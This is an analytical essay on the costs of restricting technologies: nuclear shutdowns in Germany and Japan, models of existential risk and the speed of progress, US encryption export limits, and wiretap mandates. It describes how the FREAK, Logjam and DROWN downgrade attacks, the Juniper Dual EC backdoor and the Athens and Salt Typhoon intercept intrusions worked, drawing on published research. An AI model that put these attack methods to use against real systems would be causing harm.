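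The crisis is not good evidence that the phase-out caused the shortage. Most German gas heats buildings or supplies industry, and nuclear power cannot readily replace it in those uses. France had kept its reactors, but about half were out of service for part of 2022, many because of corrosion, and it had to import electricity, some of it from Germany. The crisis also does not confirm the estimated deaths, because the data behind them end in 2017.

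### Cold homes in Japan

Japan's shutdown was quicker, and every reactor had stopped by May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 until September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies imported more coal, oil and gas, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2019), later published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi asked whether people then died because they heated their homes less.

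The researchers used monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Each region had one electricity company with regulated prices, and these prices moved almost together before the accident. Afterwards, they rose most where companies had relied heavily on nuclear power and replaced it with expensive fuel. The price rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 per cent of its electricity from reactors, but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had got 3 per cent. So the researchers could compare cities that faced different price increases in the same months.

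They found that a 10 per cent increase in price reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent, with a delay of about two months. One extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.03 per cent, compared with an hour between 15 and 19 degrees, and a 10 per cent increase in price added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect. Higher prices had no significant effect on deaths in milder weather. One would expect this pattern if people were dying in cold homes. The extra deaths were mainly from cardiovascular disease, which cold weather aggravates.

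In the 21 cities, the higher prices caused an estimated 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so Neidell and colleagues calculate that the national figure would exceed 4,500. They conclude that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself, for which they cite estimates of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

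That conclusion depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country. The accident estimates add up to about 1,360 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 in the cities. The city total also depends heavily on Sapporo, on the northern island of Hokkaido, which had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with about 40 in the cities of the Tokyo region. Sapporo has about 5% of the people in the sample but, by a rough calculation, 60% of their exposure to freezing weather. Kerosene and gas heaters are more common there, so electricity prices may matter less. The effect per freezing hour remains when the researchers leave out the northern cities, which supports the mechanism more than it supports the total.

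Nearly all the deaths from the accident came from the evacuation, which was meant to protect people. Evacuating may still have been right, because more people would otherwise have received harmful doses of radiation.

Part of the harm in Japan came from how the government handled the shortage. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that official campaigns to save electricity increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. According to Context, a news site, the public quickly cut its electricity use by 15 per cent. The government could have closed the same reactors while subsidising electricity for elderly people and telling them to keep their air conditioners on.

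Neidell and colleagues don't estimate how many accidents the shutdown prevented. The Fukushima accident had just shown that Japanese regulators had underestimated the danger from tsunamis, so the risk of running the other reactors unchanged was probably above the historical average. The best alternative may have been to inspect the reactors in turn while keeping some running. If so, the deaths are a much stronger argument against shutting down almost every reactor for years than against pausing for inspections.

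In both countries, restricting nuclear power removed one danger and left people exposed to an older one. Neidell and colleagues treat this as a warning about the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a possible danger before they have proof of it. But Germany and Japan withdrew an existing technology and replaced it with familiar ones, so the closures can't be used to judge whether it is safer to invent new things faster.

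### Tabarrok's antidotes

Tabarrok's case for faster invention starts from Bostrom's urn, in which each ball is an invention and its colour represents how dangerous it is. In the simplest version, the colours are fixed. Tabarrok points out that one invention can change how dangerous another is, and Bostrom also allows that a defence can end a period of vulnerability. Tabarrok assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one such antidote, so the main question is whether the invention or its antidote comes first.

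Suppose the urn holds ten balls, of which one is dangerous and one is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the dangerous ball comes out before the antidote with probability 1/2. If they draw two at a time, the dangerous ball and the antidote come out together with probability 1/9, so the dangerous ball comes out before the antidote with probability (1 − 1/9)/2, or 4/9. If they draw five at a time, the two come out together with probability 4/9, and the probability that the dangerous ball comes out first falls to 5/18. This is Tabarrok's reason for wanting many people to work on many inventions at once.

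Faster invention also reduces risk if a society can survive for a while without the antidote to a dangerous invention. Suppose the antidote comes three inventions after the dangerous one, and each year between them carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If inventions come every ten years, the gap lasts 30 years and the chance of disaster is about 26 per cent. If they come every five years, the gap lasts 15 years and the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

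Tabarrok offers little evidence that every dangerous invention has an antidote. He argues that harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so one of them can probably counter each dangerous one. But even a very large number of harmless inventions may include none that stops a particular weapon. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that he could not prove that an antidote always exists.

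The same commenter objected that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, whereas a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. Even if scientists published the recipe for a virus and the design of its vaccine on the same day, the virus could spread before factories made enough doses.

This objection can reverse the result. In Tabarrok's model, a society is safe when both balls come out together. If it instead needs the antidote at least one draw earlier, to allow time for deployment, the chances are as follows.

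| Balls per draw | Disaster if a simultaneous antidote works | Disaster if the antidote must come earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Drawing more balls at once makes the society safer under the first assumption and less safe under the second. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should mean a technology cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger even if both appear together, such as a vaccine that costs $1 per dose against a virus that costs $5 per infection. His arithmetic is correct under that definition, but the definition doesn't establish how many real defences qualify, and even a cheap vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

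Tabarrok's argument against imprecise regulation needs weaker assumptions. If a regulator can't tell dangerous inventions from protective ones, it will hold back both. His example is laser enrichment, a potentially cheaper way to prepare uranium for reactors or bombs. If governments banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably obey, while North Korea might not. The ban would then slow the peaceful use more than the military one. He admits that if a regulator could reliably identify a dangerous invention, it would help to hold that invention back until a defense against it was ready.

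### Growth and the hazard rate

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a related argument without assuming that every danger has its own antidote. They study the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has yet occurred. In the simplest version of their argument, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A society that develops twice as fast therefore faces the danger at each level for half as long.

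Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v the speed at which A rises. The total hazard is the sum of δ(A)/v over all the levels the society passes through, or ∫ δ(A)/v dA, and the probability of survival is exp(−∫ δ(A)/v dA). Doubling v halves the total hazard, even though the society reaches the most dangerous levels sooner. A society that stops at a level where the hazard rate stays above zero will almost certainly suffer a catastrophe eventually, however small the yearly risk.

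The society has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an economic reason why it might. A society can trade some consumption for safety. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose if civilization ends, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Under the model's assumptions, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. The economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

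This requires that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, that safety spending is effective enough to keep up with new dangers, and that governments choose reasonably good policies. One reason to doubt the last assumption is that a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each country has a motive to leave the work to others. Germany is a less obvious problem for the model. It was rich and willing to pay billions of euros a year for safety, as the model predicts, but if the estimates are right, the closures caused a net increase in deaths.

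Speed may also create risk directly, because hurried engineers may skip tests and laws may fall further behind. This can be modeled by multiplying the yearly hazard by vᵏ, where v is the speed of development and k measures how strongly haste adds to the danger. The total hazard is then ∫ δ(A)vᵏ⁻¹ dA. Faster development is still safer overall if k is below 1, and slower development is safer if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, speed makes no difference, because each advance carries the same risk whenever it happens. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase total risk if it adds enough danger of its own, or if policy fails badly enough.

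### Which risks does faster progress reduce?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which build up with time, from step risks, which come with a particular invention. A large asteroid strike is a state risk because it could happen in any year until people can deflect asteroids, so the total risk depends on how long they take to develop that ability. The first test of a device that might destroy the world is a step risk. If the test will happen anyway, holding it fifty years earlier does not by itself make it safer.

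As an invented example, suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years, until a new technology removes it, and that introducing the technology carries a one-off risk of 10 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.9, or about 74 per cent, so the total risk is about 26 per cent. If the society develops the technology in 50 years, the total risk falls to about 19 per cent. But if developing it faster doubles the one-off risk to 20 per cent, the total risk is about 28 per cent, which is higher than if the society had taken 100 years.

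Haste is worthwhile in this example as long as it keeps the one-off risk below about 18.6 per cent. This generous margin depends on the background hazard. At a yearly hazard of 0.02 per cent, haste would increase the total risk if it raised the one-off risk from 10 per cent to more than about 10.9 per cent.

The argument for speed is therefore strongest where a new technology would remove a serious existing danger, such as natural pandemics or coal smoke. Nuclear arsenals also create a risk every year, though inspections and treaties may reduce it sooner than any invention. The argument is weak where the new technology is itself the main danger, and weaker still if it creates a lasting hazard, as the atomic bomb did, because developing it earlier means living with that hazard for longer.

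A delay is useful only if people spend the time reducing the risk. In the example above, waiting ten more years would add about 2 per cent of background risk, so the delay would be worthwhile if safety work in those years cut the one-off risk from 10 per cent to less than about 8.2 per cent. Anyone proposing a slowdown, including a slowdown of AI, should be able to say what work would achieve such a reduction and who would do it.

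## Weakened encryption: American export limits and their later cost

Restricting a technology can leave equipment with weaknesses that outlast the restriction. In the 1990s, the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could export. It relaxed the limits in 2000, but researchers were still finding new ways to exploit the resulting weaknesses in 2016.

### Keys and key length

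Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a large number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys to try. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, tested 515 million keys a second on a $400 graphics card. At that rate, one card would get through every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes and every 128-bit key in about 2 × 10²² years.

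Two computers that have had no earlier contact also need a safe way to agree on a key. They use public-key methods, which rely on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the best known of these methods, the hard step is factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Factoring is far quicker than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be longer. A 512-bit RSA key is weak, and 2,048 bits is a common length today.

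### What the limits were for

American intelligence agencies relied on intercepted communications for much of the twentieth century. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, by Diffie and Landau, explains that the agencies expected commercial encryption to deprive them of sources. The government therefore treated strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it. Officials sometimes extended the law to research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers gave the talk after the university consulted its lawyers.

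By the mid-1990s, a company could easily export web software only if its secret keys had no more than 40 bits and its public keys no more than 512. Americans could use stronger keys at home, so Netscape offered two versions of its browser. The web's encryption protocol, called SSL and later TLS, had to work with both. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one, so the designers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods to the list. In SSLv2, the 1995 version, the browser met the limit by making a 128-bit key and sending 88 bits of it unencrypted, which left 40 bits secret.

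According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), the designers meant some of these key sizes to be "tractable only to NSA". But others could soon break 40-bit keys. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez cracked a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days, mostly with spare computing time on about 120 workstations.

The computer industry fought the limits for years. New regulations of 14 January 2000 let companies export much stronger encryption products, and the industry saw them as a victory (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

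### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would preserve its access without weak keys. The chip, intended mainly for telephones, encrypted each call with an 80-bit key and sent a copy of that key in a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that only the government could decrypt. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two government agencies would store the keys needed to open the field and release them for authorised wiretaps. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the police could then listen however strong the cipher was. The agencies' store of keys would also have been an attractive target for foreign spies.

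Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a different problem and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip decrypted a message only if the access field passed a check, but the check was 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random fields until one passed, then communicate with full encryption and a field the police could not use. The flaw did not let outsiders listen in, according to The New York Times (1994), but it could have made Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market.

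AT&T replied that Blaze had tested a related device, a prototype Tessera card. In an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, AT&T's spokesman said that Clipper's users could not get at the access field. NIST (1994), the American standards agency, maintained that the design had met its objective and noted that private users were free not to adopt it. But that freedom undermined the scheme, because criminals who expected a wiretap could buy something else and only law-abiding customers would hand over their keys.

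Few people bought Clipper devices, and the project had effectively ended by 1996, so nobody found out whether the two agencies could have kept the keys safe. Clipper is evidence that an access scheme can fail to catch the people it is meant for, but weaker evidence that such schemes make everyone else less secure.

### The weak methods survive

After 2000, the major browsers stopped offering export-grade encryption, and the next version of TLS prohibited it. But the code remained in widely used software libraries, and many servers still accepted the old methods. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Attack of the week* (2015) that this seemed harmless because a modern browser and server should choose strong encryption anyway. Experts also believed that almost no servers still offered the weak methods, and that an attacker would have to break a new key for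 every connection.

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) showed that this confidence was misplaced. They sent messages to TLS software in the wrong order to see what it would accept, and found the attack now called FREAK.

1. The attacker gets between a browser and a server, for example by controlling a wireless network.
2. The browser asks for ordinary RSA, but the attacker asks the server for export-grade RSA.
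3. The server replies with a signed 512-bit key, which the attacker passes on.
4. The browser should reject this key, because it did not ask for one. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept it.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter the traffic.

Many servers kept the same weak key for days, so an attacker could factor it once and use it against many visitors. Researchers broke the 512-bit key of the NSA's own website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). This let them insert content into the site but did not give them access to the agency's internal network.

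Logjam, which researchers announced in May 2015, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method, in which the two computers do their arithmetic with a large prime number that need not be secret. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used the same one, because the programmers of the Apache web server had written it into their software. After a week of computing on each of the two most common 512-bit primes, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Unlike FREAK, which needed a bug in the browser, Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server signs its numbers but not the name of the method it has chosen, so a browser cannot tell that an attacker has switched methods.

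The DROWN attack, published in March 2016, worked even against an up-to-date browser with no bug. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, then sends altered copies of their encrypted keys to a server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2. The server replies with a message encrypted under a key with only 40 secret bits. By trying all possible keys, the attacker learns whether the altered copy was valid and, if so, part of what it contained. About 40,000 queries reveal the key to one of the recorded connections. The computing took under eight hours on rented machines and cost $440. Browser makers had no practical way to prevent the attack, so every server's operator had to act.

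### Measuring the exposure

The researchers found vulnerable servers with ZMap, a program that can contact every public IPv4 address. For Logjam, they offered each web server an export-grade connection and recorded whether it accepted. For DROWN, they scanned eight types of web and email service, then looked for web servers that shared a key with any machine still accepting SSLv2. Only 17 per cent of the servers offering encrypted web pages accepted SSLv2 directly, but 33 per cent, or 11.5 million, were vulnerable, because many organisations had put the same key on an old email server.

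The table gives the results. Its FREAK figures come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack*. A trusted certificate is one that browsers accept as proof of a site's identity. The popular sites come from a list of the million most visited.

| Attack and date of scan | All encrypted web servers | Servers with trusted certificates | Popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
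| Logjam, March 2015 | not reported | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, January–February 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some servers more than once. FREAK also required a faulty browser, so not every connection to a vulnerable server was open to attack. But the faulty browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and versions of Chrome, which together had a very large share of users.

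Operators could remove the weak methods quickly once they had a reason to. In a later count by Censys, 6.5 per cent of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK, down from 36.7 per cent. Among popular sites, the share had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent.

### Juniper and the borrowed back door

Export-grade keys became dangerous because they became cheap to break. A backdoor can also fail if someone else takes control of it, as seems to have happened to Juniper Networks, an American firewall maker.

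Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006, uses two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number afterwards is impractical. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the coordinate of sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

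d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

so that person can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows. To everyone else, the output looks random. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be breakable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

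Juniper had adopted Dual EC in 2008, with its own choice of Q. It claimed that its firewalls were safe because they passed the output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined the software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys* and found that a programming error caused the firewalls to skip the second generator. Other changes in the same release made the firewalls reveal enough raw output for an attack. The team put its own Q on a firewall it had bought and decrypted the traffic.

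In 2012, intruders had done much the same to Juniper's real product, getting into the company's source code and replacing Q with a point of their own. Juniper distributed the altered version to customers, including the US federal government, from September 2012 until December 2015. If the intruders knew the matching d, as seems likely, they could read private network traffic without sending anything to the firewall.

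The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for access that only it can use. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA or anyone else knew the d for Juniper's original Q, and Juniper had not explained how it chose that point when Checkoway and colleagues wrote their paper. But if the original design gave someone exclusive access, the intruders took it over by changing little more than a constant.

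Dual EC probably made the attack on Juniper easier to hide, though it wasn't the intruders' only way in. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a decryption system from scratch would have required extensive changes, which a reviewer might have noticed, whereas no outside test could detect a different Q. Still, people able to edit Juniper's source code may not have needed Dual EC. By April 2013, somebody had also inserted a password that gave full control of the firewalls, and Juniper missed that until 2015 as well. Because Dual EC was an optional standard and not a restriction, the case bears more directly on proposals to build official access into products than on export limits.

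### Was the policy worth it?

The intelligence agencies must have gained something from the export limits, but they have not published how much. Weak encryption probably kept a good deal of foreign business and private traffic readable for several more years. It was less useful against people who took care to protect their messages. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free in 1991, and copies soon spread outside the United States.

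The agencies may have had other ways to read encrypted traffic. Adrian and colleagues estimate that special hardware costing about $13 million could complete the preparatory work for one ordinary 1,024-bit prime in a year, and that the hardware's owner could then quickly break any connection using that prime. About two-thirds of the VPN servers they sampled were set to prefer the same prime. Leaked documents about the NSA are consistent with such an attack but do not prove it. If the agency did this, it gained wide access without any law requiring weak keys. The finding is less relevant to the 1990s, when the same computation would have been far more expensive.

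The evidence of harm is also incomplete, because the scans counted vulnerable servers, not victims. There is no well-documented case of criminals using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN on a large scale, and most criminals had easier methods, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was poorly suited to ordinary criminals, because they would have to intercept the connection between a user and a website, and better suited to governments collecting intelligence. Such a government would have tried to leave no trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody was attacked.

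The greatest harm may have come earlier, while the limits were in force and millions of people outside the United States had only 40-bit encryption. I don't expect anyone to find a reliable figure for that harm now, because successful eavesdropping seldom leaves records.

In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, David Adrian blames the export rules for weakening protocols so badly that people using modern encryption were harmed. The operators and programmers who kept the old code share some of the blame. In 1996, two cryptographers predicted that their attacks on SSLv2 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it, but 6 million web servers still accepted it twenty years later. Researchers have also broken old methods that no government had weakened, so the web would have had some of these problems even without export limits.

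The FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks would have been much harder without the export limits. FREAK and Logjam relied on 512-bit export keys. The main version of DROWN relied on 40-bit keys. If the weakest encryption method had used 56-bit keys, a common standard at the time, the attacker would have had 65,536 times as many keys to try, and the computing would have cost roughly $29 million instead of $440. A faster version of DROWN, which affected 26 per cent of encrypted web servers, needed almost no computing because it exploited a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used library. Even that bug involved the unencrypted part of the key, which SSLv2 had only because of the export limits.

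### Costs after repeal

An official reviewing the policy in January 2000 would have seen none of these attacks. A team had first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, after several months of work on about 300 computers. By 2015, the same job took hours and cost about $100. The official could easily have predicted that computing would get cheaper, but would have had more trouble foreseeing that so many servers would still accept the weak keys.

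Repealing the limits allowed companies to sell strong encryption but did not require anyone to remove the weak kind. Removing it created a small, immediate risk that an old device would stop working, while the benefit was protection against an attack that nobody had yet demonstrated. Most operators therefore had little reason to remove it until researchers published such an attack.

The government could have reduced this later harm by asking software makers to give export-grade methods an expiry date, or by paying for a scan and a clean-up when it changed the rules. Neither step would have protected people while the limits applied. When a measure changes widely shared software or equipment, an estimate of its harm has to cover the whole period until the last vulnerable machines are gone, which may be decades after the law changes.

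## Wiretap access built into telephone networks

The export limits kept strong encryption out of products that American companies sold abroad. Wiretap laws apply to networks at home, and they require telephone companies to install equipment, called lawful intercept, that lets the authorities listen. Outsiders may take over access built for another purpose, as with the random number generator in Juniper's firewalls. Unlike that generator, wiretap access is required by law, and nearly everyone with a telephone depends on the network that contains it.

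### What the American law requires

Police could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to the customer's line. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them, normally as they happen, without picking up anyone else's;
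- supply call-identifying information, such as which numbers the customer called;
- hand over both in a form that the government can send to a site of its own;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the court order does not cover.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended these duties to broadband providers and many internet telephone services in 2005, according to its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

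CALEA also limits what the government can demand. Police cannot require or forbid any particular design, and a carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to decrypt them. This gives the government less access than the Clipper chip would have. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* section requires both legal authority and a deliberate step by a carrier employee for a tap inside the carrier's switching premises, so the police are not supposed to be able to switch it on themselves.

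A switch is the computer that connects one telephone to another. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis describe how lawful intercept worked on a widely used model made by the Swedish company Ericsson. When someone makes a call from a tapped phone, software in the switch sends a copy of the conversation to a police line. A separate management program lists the taps that the carrier's staff have requested. An auditor can compare this list with the taps actually running, and a running tap that nobody requested is probably illegal.

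An intruder who controls a telephone switch can listen to any customer without going near the phone, because mobile calls are encrypted over the radio link but not in the middle of the network. The wiretap is designed to be hidden from customers, so they won't notice a spy using it either. A foreign intelligence service that reads the list of wiretap targets can also find out which of its agents the police have identified.

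### The Athens affair

In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, somebody installed illicit software on three switches belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The software tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; senior naval staff; peace activists; and an employee of the US embassy. The switches sent copies of their calls to 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered over the summer.

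A routine upgrade in early 2003 had put part of Ericsson's lawful intercept product into Vodafone's switches, although Vodafone had not bought it. The upgrade included the software that copies calls but not the management program that normally controls it. Without that program, Vodafone had no list of requests to compare with the running taps. The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of software in the switch so that they could start the copying directly. They also hid their list of tapped numbers in a separate area of memory and changed the command that displayed running programs. They could turn off the log by typing an innocuous command followed by six spaces.

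The intrusion was discovered because the intruders made a mistake when they updated their software on 24 January 2005. The update stopped some text messages from getting through, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in the switch's regular copies of its memory, then reconstructed about 6,500 lines of the intruders' code.

Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software on 8 March, two days before he told the government. This almost certainly warned the intruders, and the police lost their chance to trace the receiving phones. Costas Tsalikidis, who headed the company's network planning, died in an apparent suicide at about the same time, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection with the taps. More evidence was lost that summer when a server upgrade wiped access logs and Vodafone destroyed old visitor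 books on its usual schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say in 2007 who had done the wiretapping. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former official at the US embassy, but no trial has established who was responsible.

The case clearly shows intruders using lawful intercept software to spy on a government. It is weaker evidence against laws that require such software, because the Greek decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, after Vodafone had removed the illicit code. Vodafone's switches probably contained the dormant function because Ericsson sold similar software to carriers in many countries, including countries that required it. If so, a mandate in one country can make people in another easier to spy on.

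The full product might even have made the taps easier to detect, because auditors could have compared two lists. But intruders who could change what the switch displayed might have defeated that check too. They might also have managed without Ericsson's copying function, though they would have had to write more code and risk more of the kind of faults that eventually exposed them. Spinellis reports that Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, and Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, both concluded that intercept interfaces attract abuse, and that Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure. Vodafone's failures suggest that both researchers were right.

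### Salt Typhoon

The largest known American case began to emerge in the autumn of 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. According to TechTarget's account of that report, the group might also have kept access to the systems the carriers use to answer court-ordered requests.

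In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The agencies said the hackers had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers' targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff, according to The Record.

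The group hit at least eight American communications companies according to the FCC, and at least nine according to Gallagher (2026) in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. An FBI advisory cited in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* put its targets at organisations in more than 80 countries, not all of them telephone companies.

The number of people affected is even less certain. According to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), a senior FBI official said that most of the people whose records the hackers collected were probably in the Washington area, and that the hackers had listened to calls or read texts in a limited number of cases. EPIC, a privacy group, says the attack exposed the content and records of more than a million Americans' communications. Given the FBI official's account, a very large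 number is plausible for records but not for content.

The hackers were also hard to remove. In December 2024, months after the investigation began, American officials thought the hackers probably still had access. The following August, CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory that described Chinese state hackers keeping long-term access to networks in several countries.

### How the hackers got in and what they reached

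The original break-ins do not appear to have depended on lawful intercept, although EPIC describes a widespread belief that CALEA made the attack possible. The FCC says the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, not undiscovered flaws. Gallagher reports that they used SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions, for some early reconnaissance, but that two former officials said they did not get in that way. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan House report that ties the attack to equipment and network links that three Chinese state carriers had kept in the United States.

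An FBI official said that the intercept systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Carriers keep call records for billing and running their networks, so hackers could have stolen those even without CALEA. The information about court orders existed only because of government surveillance. But carriers would receive court orders even without a law that standardised their equipment, so CALEA is not wholly responsible for that loss either.

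The stolen calls and texts are the hardest part to assess because official statements do not establish whether the hackers used the built-in taps, as in Athens, or captured traffic elsewhere in the network. Tech Policy Press blames the access that CALEA requires, but accepts that it is unclear whether intercept systems were the main way in or the main target. If the hackers used the taps, the mandate helped them spy on a presidential candidate. If not, Salt Typhoon is mostly a case of badly protected networks, from which the hackers also obtained intercept records.

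### Advice to encrypt, and a short-lived security rule

In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA told Americans that "encryption is your friend" and advised them not to send unencrypted messages. Insurance Journal's *US Official Fighting Chinese Telecom Intrusions Urges More Encryption* (2024) called this a stark break with earlier government messages. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so anyone tapping the switch gets only scrambled data.

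The Intercept (2024) reported that an FBI official on the same call still favoured "responsibly managed" encryption, which the bureau defines as encryption that protects users but lets companies provide readable content when a court orders it. The two pieces of advice conflict, because a Chinese spy might use the same access that the FBI wants. Encryption would have protected the content of the calls and texts that the hackers obtained from a few people, but carriers would still have had their ordinary records of whom their customers telephone.

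In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under the ruling, a carrier that kept default passwords, did not use multifactor authentication or failed to patch known flaws would probably be breaking the law. The FCC also proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

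A new majority cancelled both measures that November. It argued that the relevant section covers only live interception within a carrier's switching premises, not the security of the whole network, and that the commission cannot enforce the statute without adopting rules. It also called the ruling vague and preferred cooperation, noting that carriers had agreed to patch faster and tighten access. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the attack had revealed how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

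The majority may well be right about the statute, whose wording is narrow. Its claim that the ruling did not respond to the real threat is less convincing, since the majority itself says the hackers exploited known flaws, and the ruling's demands included patching such flaws. On the majority's reading, CALEA requires carriers to provide a sensitive function but doesn't require them to secure the network around it, so that network's security depends on other laws and voluntary promises.

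Gallagher describes a report that CISA commissioned in June 2022, which warned of major structural weaknesses in American telephone networks. The agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right, because Congress might not have acted, and the hackers did not get in through SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report.

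### The breach of the FBI's own system

Wiretap records are also at risk after they leave the carrier. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants. *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) first reported the incident in March. Later that month, the Justice Department classed it as a "major incident", a legal category for breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other American interests.

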